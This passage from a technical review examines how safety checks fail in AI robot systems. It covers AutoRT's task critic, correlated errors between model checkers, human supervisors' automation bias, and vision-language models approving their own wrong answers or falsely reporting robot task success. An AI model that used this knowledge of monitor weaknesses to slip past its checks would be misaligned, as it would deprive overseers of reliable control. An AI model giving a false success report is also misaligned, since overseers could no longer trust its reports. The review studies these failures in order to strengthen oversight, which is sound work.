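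Real checkers also reject correct answers, so too many checks can do harm. In another of Han's examples, the checker accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The proportion of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and drops to 62% after twenty. Most of the remaining wrong answers pass nearly every time, but few correct answers pass that reliably, so further checks remove correct answers faster. With these extra checks, a robot that keeps proposing tasks until enough pass would attempt more hazardous ones.

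These figures come from formulas and simulated data. Han has not yet measured the correlation for a real pair of models, and 0.3 is an assumption. The statistical model also treats all checks as interchangeable, which is reasonable for repeated calls to one critic but less so for critics from different families. Its general conclusions are more reliable than its numbers, because the gains must shrink whenever some errors are more likely than others to get past the checker.

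### The effective number of checks

A single figure can summarise how much a group of correlated checks is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples:

effective number of checks = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the actual number of checks and r is the average pairwise correlation between their errors. The effective number of checks is k when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. For values of r in between, adding checks cannot raise the effective number above 1/r.

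Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

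The formula suits votes and averages better than vetoes, where a hazard must get past every check. In the example with the 5% blind spot, the correlation between the two critics' misses is about 0.47. By the formula, a very large number of such critics would be worth 2.1 independent ones. But they would still miss 5% of hazards, the same share as 1.3 independent critics with a 10% miss rate. The formula can also underestimate protection. In Han's five-check example, which has no complete blind spot, it gives 2.3 when the true value is 2.5. Two groups of critics with the same average correlation can offer quite different protection, depending on how many hazards they all miss.

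### When the proposer shares the blind spot

The critic's miss rate, taken so far as a given 10%, depends on which hazards it has to judge, and the proposer chooses those. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the joint-failure formula to a model that writes software and another that checks it. For robots, a is the chance that the proposer suggests a hazardous task in a given scene, and b is the chance that the critic would miss it. If both are high in the same scenes, even the first check is weaker than its average miss rate suggests. A critic might miss 10% of the hazards that engineers wrote to test it but 20% of those that its own proposer comes up with. The Swiss cheese picture fits this case poorly because the hazards arrive more often where the holes are, rather than at random points on the slice.

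A critic's miss rate can also rise when the proposer improves. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes solve school-level maths problems and asked GPT-4o mini, now an old model, to check the solutions without knowing the right answers. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from a model 28 times larger. The checker came from another developer and stayed the same throughout, so the most likely explanation is that stronger models make subtler mistakes. They call these percentages blind-spot rates, but the checker judged each answer only once, so repeated checks might have caught some of the errors.

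Stronger checkers missed far fewer wrong answers. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of one model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5% and 9%. The stronger checkers also rejected more correct answers. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong.

The checker's own verdicts did not reveal the problem. In one trial, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model that wrote the answers. The error rate estimated from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

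## What AutoRT's tests and human supervisors caught

Ahn and colleagues tested AutoRT's critic twice, first on ordinary scenes and then on scenes they had filled with things the robot should leave alone. The published counts allow a rough check of whether the proposer and the critic fail on the same cases, though that was not the tests' purpose and the samples are small. The counts also show how much the system relied on people to catch what the critic let through.

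### Ordinary scenes

In the first test, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the proposer generated for 64 scenes. They counted a task as acceptable only if it was both safe and feasible, which left 228 acceptable tasks (88%) and 31 unsuitable ones. The critic accepted 214 tasks, of which 200 (93%) were acceptable.

The critic was still weak despite that improvement. It rejected only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks (55%) and accepted the other 14. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so most of its 45 rejections were mistakes. Ahn and colleagues prefer too many rejections to too few, which is reasonable for a robot that can always practise something else, but this critic made both kinds of error. Because the test included only 31 unsuitable tasks, the true rejection rate for such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

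All 14 misses were tasks the proposer wrote for teleoperation. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the proposer's prompt, which encourages highly varied tasks. The critic's prompt may also have contributed. It limits the scripted pick to picking up objects and lists the few things RT-2 can do, but describes teleoperation only as asking a human for help. That description gives the critic little basis for rejecting an awkward task as impossible.

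A task can be unsuitable without being dangerous. Peeling a banana with one arm is unsuitable, for example, but attempting it would only waste an episode. In a separate test of the proposer's output before filtering, 13 of 75 tasks (17%) were infeasible, and this rose to 17 of 75 when the prompt also gave the robot a theme such as gardening. Only 12% of tasks in the ordinary scenes were unsuitable for any reason, so most of the unsuitable tasks could easily have been merely infeasible. The critic's 45% miss rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would accept a dangerous task.

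### Scenes with deliberate hazards

For the second test, Ahn and colleagues set up five scenes that included people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. They used three versions of the proposer's prompt. One included the robot constitution, one omitted it, and the third gave the robot's job as disassembling the office, with suggested tasks such as poking a person with a pen and breaking a window. Each set of proposals then went to two versions of the critic, one with the constitution and one without.

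| Proposer's prompt | Unsuitable proposals | Rejected by critic without constitution | Rejected by critic with constitution | Accepted by critic with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 36 of 49 | 4 (11%) | 34 (94%) | 2 |
| No constitution | 41 of 50 | 12 (29%) | 35 (85%) | 6 |
| Constitution | 15 of 50 | 2 (13%) | 10 (67%) | 5 |

The constitution clearly helped at both stages. It cut the share of unsuitable proposals from 82% to 30% when included in the proposer's prompt, and raised the rejection rate in every row when included in the critic's. The critic without it still had the 14 worked examples, some of which cite by number rules that were no longer in its prompt, so examples alone were evidently not enough. Ahn and colleagues list ten tasks for one scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher. The critic without the constitution accepted nine of them, including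 cutting paper with the scissors. The critic with it accepted only the task described earlier, rotating the extinguisher.

The figure of 10 rejections in the bottom row corrects a misprint in Ahn and colleagues' table, which gives the rate as 26/39. That cannot be right, because this proposer produced only 15 unsuitable tasks. The critic accepted 30 of the 50 proposals, and 25 of those were suitable, so it must have accepted 5 unsuitable tasks and rejected 10. Somebody probably copied 26/39 by accident from a neighbouring cell, where it is the share of the other critic's accepted tasks that were suitable. The mistake is easy to overlook because 26/39 and 10/15 both equal two-thirds. It appears in both the first version of the paper, from January 2024, and the revision.

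Ahn and colleagues conclude that the constitution works best when both the proposer's and the critic's prompts contain it. That is true of useful output, since the critic accepted 25 suitable tasks with this combination, compared with 13 when the proposer's prompt asked for unsafe tasks. But the critic also let through five unsuitable tasks rather than two, and it missed a larger share of the unsuitable tasks from this proposer, the most careful one, than from any other.

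### Whether the proposer and the critic failed together

If the two stages failed independently, the critic would miss the same share of unsuitable tasks whichever proposer wrote them. It missed 2 of the 36 (5.6%) that came from the unsafe prompt. The proposer with the constitution produced unsuitable tasks 30% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.7%, so fewer than one of its 50 proposals should have been both unsuitable and accepted. Five were, or 10%. This is six times the expected rate, and the difference between the two rates is the covariance from the joint-failure formula.

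Ghanem calls this kind of comparison a coincident-failure ratio. It divides a checker's miss rate on one producer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source, so a ratio of 1 indicates independence. The ratio of 6 depends heavily on the choice of baseline. It falls to 2.3 if the baseline is the 41 unsuitable tasks that the proposer generated without the constitution, of which the critic missed 6.

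Chance could explain some of this difference. If the critic were equally good at catching both sets of tasks, a gap as large as the one between 2 in 36 and 5 in 15 would arise about 2% of the time, and one as large as that between 6 in 41 and 5 in 15 about 12% of the time. Both percentages understate the role of chance because they treat the tasks as independent. The tasks came from only five scenes, about ten per scene, and one badly described object could have produced all five misses.

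The hazards also differed between the rows. A language model prompted for unsafe tasks writes ones that name the knife or the person, and the critic can reject those on the wording alone. A proposer that has the constitution leaves out most such tasks, and the unsuitable ones that remain are likely to be subtler. The critic's wrong rejections support this. It rejected 10 of the 35 suitable tasks from the proposer with the constitution, but none of the 13 from the unsafe prompt. The whole set from the proposer with the constitution seems to have been harder to sort, as one would expect if the clear-cut cases had already been left out.

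A shared model also can't explain why the rows differ. Presumably the same language model wrote the tasks in all three, and only its prompt changed. Any blind spots that model and the critic shared from training would have been present in every row, including the one where the critic caught 94%. The comparison therefore shows at most what happens when two stages follow the same rules. It doesn't show how a critic from another model family would have done.

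These distinctions do not change the share of bad tasks that got through, which was 10%, but they matter when choosing a remedy, because missing information and poor judgement need different fixes. Ahn and colleagues do not print the five tasks, so readers cannot tell whether missing information or poor judgement was to blame. As in the first test, some may have been merely infeasible.

The bottom row also gives some support to AutoRT's design. A critic without the constitution caught 2 of the 15 unsuitable tasks, and one with it caught 10. The proposer had already been given the same rules and was probably the same model, yet having the critic apply them again caught eight more tasks. One likely reason is that the proposer has to invent ten creative tasks while obeying the rules, whereas the critic only has to judge them. The two stages therefore did not share all their blind spots, though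 they may well have shared some.

### What the teleoperators caught

In the ordinary scenes, the teleoperators refused all 14 unsuitable tasks that the critic had accepted. Ahn and colleagues cite this as evidence that AutoRT needs human supervision. It is the best result for any check in their paper, but the sample is small. A person who missed 19% of unsuitable tasks would still have a 5% chance of catching 14 in a row. The paper also does not explain whether the people who labelled the tasks worked independently of the teleoperators. If refusals influenced the labels, the perfect score was partly guaranteed.

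There are good reasons to expect teleoperators to do well, though. A teleoperator given the task "pick toy" has to steer the gripper to the object and would find the sleeping kitten on the way, while the critic has only the task's wording. AutoRT's guardrails also require the teleoperator to confirm that each task makes sense before demonstrating it, on the grounds that they are already there.

People teleoperated the robots in only 4% of the episodes. The guardrails include no human check of each task in the other 74,229, in which the robot controlled its own arm. Those tasks were simpler, and none of the critic's 14 misses came from them, but Ahn and colleagues do not report how many of the 259 tasks were of that kind. If one task in 1,000 were unsuitable, the robots would have attempted about 74 unsuitable tasks without anyone having approved them.

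### Supervision from across the room

For those episodes, AutoRT relied on people watching the robots. Unless a barrier enclosed the workspace, at least one person had to keep every robot within line of sight, and Google DeepMind adds that this person had a physical switch to deactivate them. Unlike the critic, a supervisor in the room does not depend on the VLM's description. But watching a robot is different from vetting its task. A supervisor can see an arm swinging towards a colleague but, from several metres away, may not notice that the gripper is descending on a kitten rather than a toy.

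Staff also removed objects that would be unsafe for a robot to handle. They did this before any model was involved, so this safeguard cannot share a model's errors. It works only for hazards that somebody foresaw, and would not have stopped a kitten from wandering in later. Because staff had removed many of the hazards that would have tested the critic, the seven months of operation are weak evidence of how well it works.

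Some of AutoRT's supervisors watched as many as eight robots each, and whether one person can do that depends on what they have to do. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with expert drone operators, concludes that one experienced person can monitor the condition of up to 15 aircraft with moderate automation, but can manage the missions of no more than three. Office robots differ from drones, and the limit varies with the difficulty of the mission and the quality of the tools. Still, the gap between 15 and 3 suggests that AutoRT's supervisors could comfortably notice a robot behaving oddly but would have struggled to judge whether every task was sensible.

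People who supervise more robots have a higher workload and can lose track of what is going on, while greater automation may make them complacent, according to work by Wong and Seet cited in the survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026). *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested people who were watching autonomous vehicles for rare hazards. They understood the situation better when the interface used touch signals, alone or with visual ones, than when it was purely visual, and their workload did not rise.

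Fleet-DAgger, a method that *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes, sends supervisors to the robots in a fleet that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. This makes good use of scarce supervisors, but it can miss mistakes caused by shared blind spots. If the VLM wrongly identifies an object as a toy and the critic accepts the task, both with high confidence, the robot is not uncertain and has not failed yet, so no supervisor is sent. Gemini Robotics ER 2's ability to ask for help when unsure has the same limitation. People would also have to check some randomly chosen tasks to catch confident mistakes.

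### Judging after the model has answered

Suppose the supervisor does look, and sees the camera image beside the VLM's description, a proposed task and the critic's approval. The image is good evidence, but the two models' conclusions could affect how the supervisor interprets it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A supervisor with this bias could see the kitten in the image and still agree with the models that it is a toy.

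Radiologists have made mistakes of this kind. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated, so the experiment measured trust in supposed AI advice rather than the effect of a real product.

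Other experts have resisted wrong AI advice better. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but its estimate influenced their second answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did, and more when they were short of time. A person watching five robots would usually be short of time too. These results are not directly comparable with Dratsch's, because Dratsch's low scores cover only the images with wrong suggestions.

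*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something outside their usual work. When experts did realistic versions of their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. This suggests that trained robot supervisors would be less prone to it than the volunteers in most experiments, although Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias while reading the kind of image they read at work.

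Whether people catch an error also depends on its type. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the rules for what counts as an emission to recognise. By analogy, a supervisor would probably notice when a task mentions an object missing from the image, but be less likely to notice when a correctly named object makes the task dangerous. People who were sceptical of AI did better, while a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Participants also flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the right answer, so a supervisor who must write a replacement for every task they reject may reject too few.

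*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a robot supervisor's position. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of the five (missing about 15%), and those who followed the robot found 3.3 (missing about 34%).

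Both groups spent about the same time on each board and examined about the same area. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people who followed the robot looked without really seeing. If so, a company cannot confirm that its supervisors are an independent check by recording how long they spend on each image.

Yet a second look can work even when the second person knows the first one's answer. In Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people searched cluttered images for a rare letter, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. Some worked as second inspectors and saw marks that they thought a reliable partner had made. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. But when the marks stopped appearing in the last part of the session, they found about as many letters as people working alone. Pairs whose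 second inspector saw marks found 67% of the letters, compared with 36% for people working alone. Pairs whose second inspector saw no marks found about the same share, 70%.

These people had only one task. In an earlier experiment that Cymek reviews, participants handled three jobs at once while running a simulated chemical plant. Those who checked second and could see a reliable partner's verdicts did far less checking themselves. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain why the results differed. Watching several robots is much more like running the plant than doing a single task.

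Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair of checkers, so a person can lose it by reading the machine's verdict first, and recommends that people form their own judgement before seeing the machine's. For a robot, this would mean showing the supervisor the image and asking what is on the floor, then revealing the description and the proposed task. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so a supervisor could do it only for a sample of tasks or while overseeing fewer robots.

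Supervisors also need practice at finding hazards, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners inspect. A company with a robot fleet could similarly send its supervisors an occasional task that they should reject. That would keep them alert, and the share they accepted would measure how often they miss hazards.

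## When a model checks its own visual judgement

People cannot closely review every task a robot proposes, so developers also want an automated second check. The easiest way to add one is to call the same VLM that judged the scene. If this checker receives the camera image, which AutoRT's critic did not, it does not have to rely on a description that may be wrong. But it has the same weights as the model that wrote the description, so it may misread the image in the same way.

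The most detailed measurements come from medicine. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open VLMs on five sets of questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or where an abnormality lies. Each model first answered a question. A new call to the same model then received the image, question and answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. This second call had no record of the first and no information about who wrote the answer.

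On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, with rates from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. They accepted about 81% of their right answers, so acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right.

### Leniency or a shared mistake

A checker that approves almost everything will accept most wrong answers, whoever wrote them. To test whether models accept their own errors more often than other models' errors, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge every answer, so every acceptance was a false one.

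They then fitted a statistical model to the 122,364 verdicts. One term measures how lenient each checker is in general, and another measures how readily checkers in general accept each author's wrong answers. A third measures how much more likely a checker is to accept a wrong answer that it wrote itself, after accounting for the other two.

This last effect was positive for all six models. A checker's odds of accepting a wrong answer were from 2.32 times (Lingshu) to 8.53 times (MedGemma) as high when the answer was its own. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. If a checker would accept another model's wrong answer 60% of the time, it would accept its own 78% of the time at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

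All six checkers had the same images, so image quality cannot explain why each favoured its own errors. The result is therefore good evidence that stages can fail together because they reason alike, even when their information is accurate. The effect may arise partly because a model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, whereas some of the other models' errors come from questions it could answer and therefore check. The statistical model adjusts for how well each checker does on each question, which should remove some of this difference but perhaps not all.

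Models might also just prefer their own style of answer. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models favoured their own right answers, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. The gap varied widely between models, from 26 points for Gemma 4 to minus 7 for Phi-4. A general preference for their own output therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

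### Solving the question again

Hiding the first answer from the checker prevents that answer from influencing it, but usually doesn't correct the error. When Jin and colleagues had the models solve the questions again with the first answers hidden, 79.0% of the wrong answers were followed by one that was identical to or compatible with the original error. In a related sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8% of the new answers were right.

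Another possible explanation is that the checkers make too little use of the image. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one they could find for the same type of question. The checkers still accepted about 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the correct ones. The image clearly had some influence, since many verdicts changed, but they changed at similar rates for right and wrong answers. This test is not decisive, because a similar scan may show the same disease. In a smaller test, marking the relevant part of the image or cropping to it did not reliably help.

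In one experiment, models checked visual judgements more accurately when given a fact that settled the question. Five models had to check whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 57% when given the region's true position along the relevant axis, and 44% when given its position along the other axis. The positions came from human annotations, so the experiment doesn't show that a VLM can find the right evidence unaided.

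### From medical scans to robot scenes

A robot in an office mostly encounters ordinary objects, which VLMs handle better than medical scans. Jin and colleagues found that the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones, depending on the model. A model near the medical average of 71% would therefore accept roughly 37% to 49% of its wrong answers about everyday pictures. This estimate is rough because the comparison used samples from only two benchmarks of each kind.

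Larger models would probably do better. In *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), outside VLMs of different sizes checked the answers of two Qwen models, and the larger checkers generally led to more accurate final answers. The 71% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a modern robot. The tendency of models to accept their own errors is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in all six models, but none of these experiments measured it on robot tasks.

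*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that VLMs are too lenient in general. Models judged attempts at tasks on websites, on desktop computers and with a robot arm that had to assemble a stand and hang a wrench on it. They tended to approve flawed attempts, and some caught only half of the failures. They did so even when the attempts came from agents built on other models, so the leniency does not depend on shared weights. A robot that checks itself could have both this general leniency and an extra tendency to approve its own mistakes.

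### When the error appears to be someone else's

Language models have a similar weakness with text alone, where the cause is clearer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering. This meaning of "blind spot" is narrower than the one used so far, because the model can correct the error when it comes from the user but not when it is the model's own.

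The likely cause is that the conversations used to fine-tune chat models consist mostly of polished replies, which seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and fine-tuning one model on about 5,300 examples of reasoning, many with corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. The models could already correct these errors but needed a prompt to do so. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

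Naturally occurring errors are harder to expose. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% figure therefore measures a difference between two controlled conditions, not the share of everyday mistakes that changing the speaker would fix.

Jin and colleagues' checkers already received each answer as an unattributed proposal in a new context, and they still favoured their own errors. AutoRT's critic also received its tasks as text from elsewhere. Presenting an error as someone else's helps when the model can already recognise it, but it gives the model no new visual information. If the model cannot distinguish a toy from an animal in the image, attributing the word "toy" to someone else will not help.

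The probes by Veikherman and colleagues suggested, though, that the model often has the visual information but fails to use it. A more specific question might get the model to use it, which a general request to check the answer often fails to do.

### The case for asking the same model

The simplest improvement is to have the model review its work in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the text. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse than the new session. The new-session reviews were also in English and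 the original-session reviews in Korean, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. A new session is a sensible default for a second review, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on it for safety.

The wording of the check also affects accuracy. Zhu and colleagues had a small VLM check its answers with different prompts and revise those it rejected. On one benchmark, its final accuracy ranged from 47% to 52% depending on the prompt alone, and no prompt was best on all three benchmarks. When the model wrote its own checking questions, the method worked less well the more it wrote, perhaps because the uncertainty behind the original answer carried over into the questions.

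Their method, MOTIVE, uses five prompts to have the model examine an answer from different angles, then averages the resulting scores. It also trains the model to make these judgements, using questions with known answers. MOTIVE outperformed other self-checking methods on five benchmarks, including one of medical images, so a model can learn to check itself better. However, averaging helps less when the errors of the five views are correlated. Zhu and colleagues' formula for the benefit is equivalent to Kish's formula for the effective number of checks. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the five views would help only as much as about 1.7 independent ones.

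The more specific remedy is MirageCheck, which Jin and colleagues designed after their experiments. It re-examines only answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer, to produce a rival answer. Three steps follow, each in a new context with some information hidden. The right-hand column shows these steps applied to a made-up robot scene in which a VLM has called a furry object on the floor a toy.

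| Step | What the model receives | What it must do | Illustration: toy or animal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Both answers, but no image | Write a neutral question that would distinguish them | "Describe any seams, labels or stitched features on the object." |
| Measure | The image and that question, but neither answer | Report what is visible | "Continuous fur, with no seams, labels or stitching visible." |
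| Bind | The report and both answers, in random order and without showing which was the original | Choose the answer that the report supports better | "Animal", so the system withdraws its approval of "toy" |

The rival answer helps identify what needs checking and does not count as a vote against the original. Both answers are hidden during the Measure step. When Jin and colleagues revealed them there in a test on one dataset, false acceptance rose by 3 percentage points.

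Averaged over the six models, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8%. Self-Grounded Verification, an earlier method from Andrade and colleagues in which the model states what it would expect before judging, reduced it to 59.4%. In a table arranged by dataset, Jin and colleagues also report an average of 39.5% for MirageCheck. The two MirageCheck averages should match because they cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. Since they don't, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

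The method also rejects more right answers. We can infer from the averages by model that the share rejected rose from about 19% to 36%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, rose only from 55% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A robot that chooses its own tasks may be able to tolerate the extra rejections, but it would still accept well over a third of its errors.

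MirageCheck is also slow because it needs about nine model calls per answer. To test whether the extra calls alone explained the gain, Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote of nine ordinary checks. Among the cases where every method gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%. However, they ran the vote at temperature zero, which makes a model's replies nearly identical each time. The majority was therefore unlikely to differ much from a single check, and a vote with more varied replies would have been a fairer test.

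The method would need some changes for use on a robot. If the VLM is likely to answer "toy" again, the developer could make "animal" the default alternative for any soft, furry object. Bind chooses between two answers, but a robot also needs the option to answer "cannot tell". Measure still relies on the same VLM, which might mistake a fold in the fur for a seam. Asking about movement in a video would add evidence that the first judgement did not use.

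### Five rounds of feedback

So far, a false acceptance has affected only one answer. Many systems also return the checker's verdict to the model that produced the answer, so that it can improve. Jin and colleagues ran this loop for five rounds, returning the checker's verdict and explanation each time.

Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong, and accepted, at the end. Only 1.5% to 5.9% became correct. Average accuracy over all answers fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The instructions may have contributed to this drop, since they called for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict and could have led the models to change some right answers.

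With MirageCheck as the checker, accuracy stayed at 41.3%. The share of initially wrong answers that received at least one false acceptance fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, although it rose for MedGemma on three of the five datasets. Better checking therefore kept the loop from lowering accuracy but did not help it raise accuracy.

### Robots that grade their own attempts

In robotics, a false acceptance can also end up in training data. *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects recordings without human help after people have supplied two to five demonstrations. A VLM lists the objects in view, proposes a task and plans how to undo it so the robot can start again. A separate network moves the arm. A language model then turns the task into a question, such as whether the ball is on the plate, and a VLM answers it from an image of the result.

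That answer determines what the system saves and what it does next. If the task and its reversal both pass, the system stores both recordings and repeats the task. If the task fails, it discards the recording and makes a new plan. If the model wrongly accepts a failed attempt, the system therefore adds it to the data as a success, and the robot then tries to reverse a task it never completed.

Wang and colleagues do not explicitly say that the planner and the judge are the same model, though they call both "the VLM". Even if the models are different, an error could pass from the planner to the judge through the question the judge is asked. If the planner lists a sleeping animal as a toy, the judge might be asked whether the toy is in the box. The judge has the image, but the question is about where the object is and already calls it a toy.

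Wang and colleagues do not report how often the judge was right. They tested task performance in simulation, resetting the scene from the simulator's own records, and they give examples rather than success rates for a real robot. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gives a better idea of how reliable such judges are. It tested whether 13 VLMs could tell if robot attempts had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. On assembly tasks that depend on precise contact between parts, no model exceeded 0.60. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

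If the robot rarely succeeds, a judge of this quality can save more failures than successes to a dataset. Suppose it classifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and the robot succeeds 21% of the time, as AutoRT's scripted pick did. Of every 1,000 attempts, the judge would pass about 162 successes and 182 failures, so more than half of the saved "successes" would be failures. If the robot succeeded 80% of the time, only about 7% would be. AutoRT did not filter its data this way, but a new robot learning a difficult skill could easily have a success rate as low as 21%.

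The errors may also tend towards false reports of success. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma 4's reasoning for answers it got wrong and found that it often mentioned an ambiguity and then treated the attempt as successful. In one recording, the gripper dropped an apple before reaching a bowl, yet the model's output described the apple as clearly visible inside. This was an informal reading of one model's output, so it does not establish how common the pattern is. Gemma's reasoning was also longer for wrong answers than for right ones, which suggests that more reasoning alone would not fix the errors.

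Cropping the image helped a little. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first find the part of the scene that would show the outcome, then judge a crop of that area. Balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, with 223 wrong verdicts corrected and 160 correct ones made wrong. A majority vote of the three best judges gave a similar gain, from 0.76 to 0.78.

FailBench covers only whether the robot completed its task, not whether the task was a good idea. A judge could get every case right and still pass a recording of a robot successfully putting a kitten into a toy box.

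## Using a different model family as the checker

Jin and colleagues found that VLMs accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. A checker from another model family should be less likely to repeat the first model's mistake, but it cannot help if it receives the same faulty description or blurred image as the previous stage. When the input is good, the benefit depends on how differently the two families fail, which researchers have measured mostly on text.

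### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to nine wrong options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone.

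Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Two models that shared neither would still agree about 40% of the time when both were wrong, three times the rate expected by chance.

On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. Someone who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less diversity than they expect.

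For robots, the closest relationships between models matter most. The Llama vision model and its text-only relative chose the same wrong option on 97% of the questions they both missed, so one would add little as a check on the other. Such overlaps can also be hard to spot. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

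These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They apply most directly to a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the describer's. If both call a kitten a toy, the comparison misses the error. For a critic that only accepts or rejects, the important figure is how often both models accept the same bad task.

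### Errors become more alike as models improve

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement makes good models look too similar. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

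CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, using the probability that each assigns to every option. Expected agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If p and q are the average probabilities they give to the right answer, and every question has n options, then:

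expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (n − 1)

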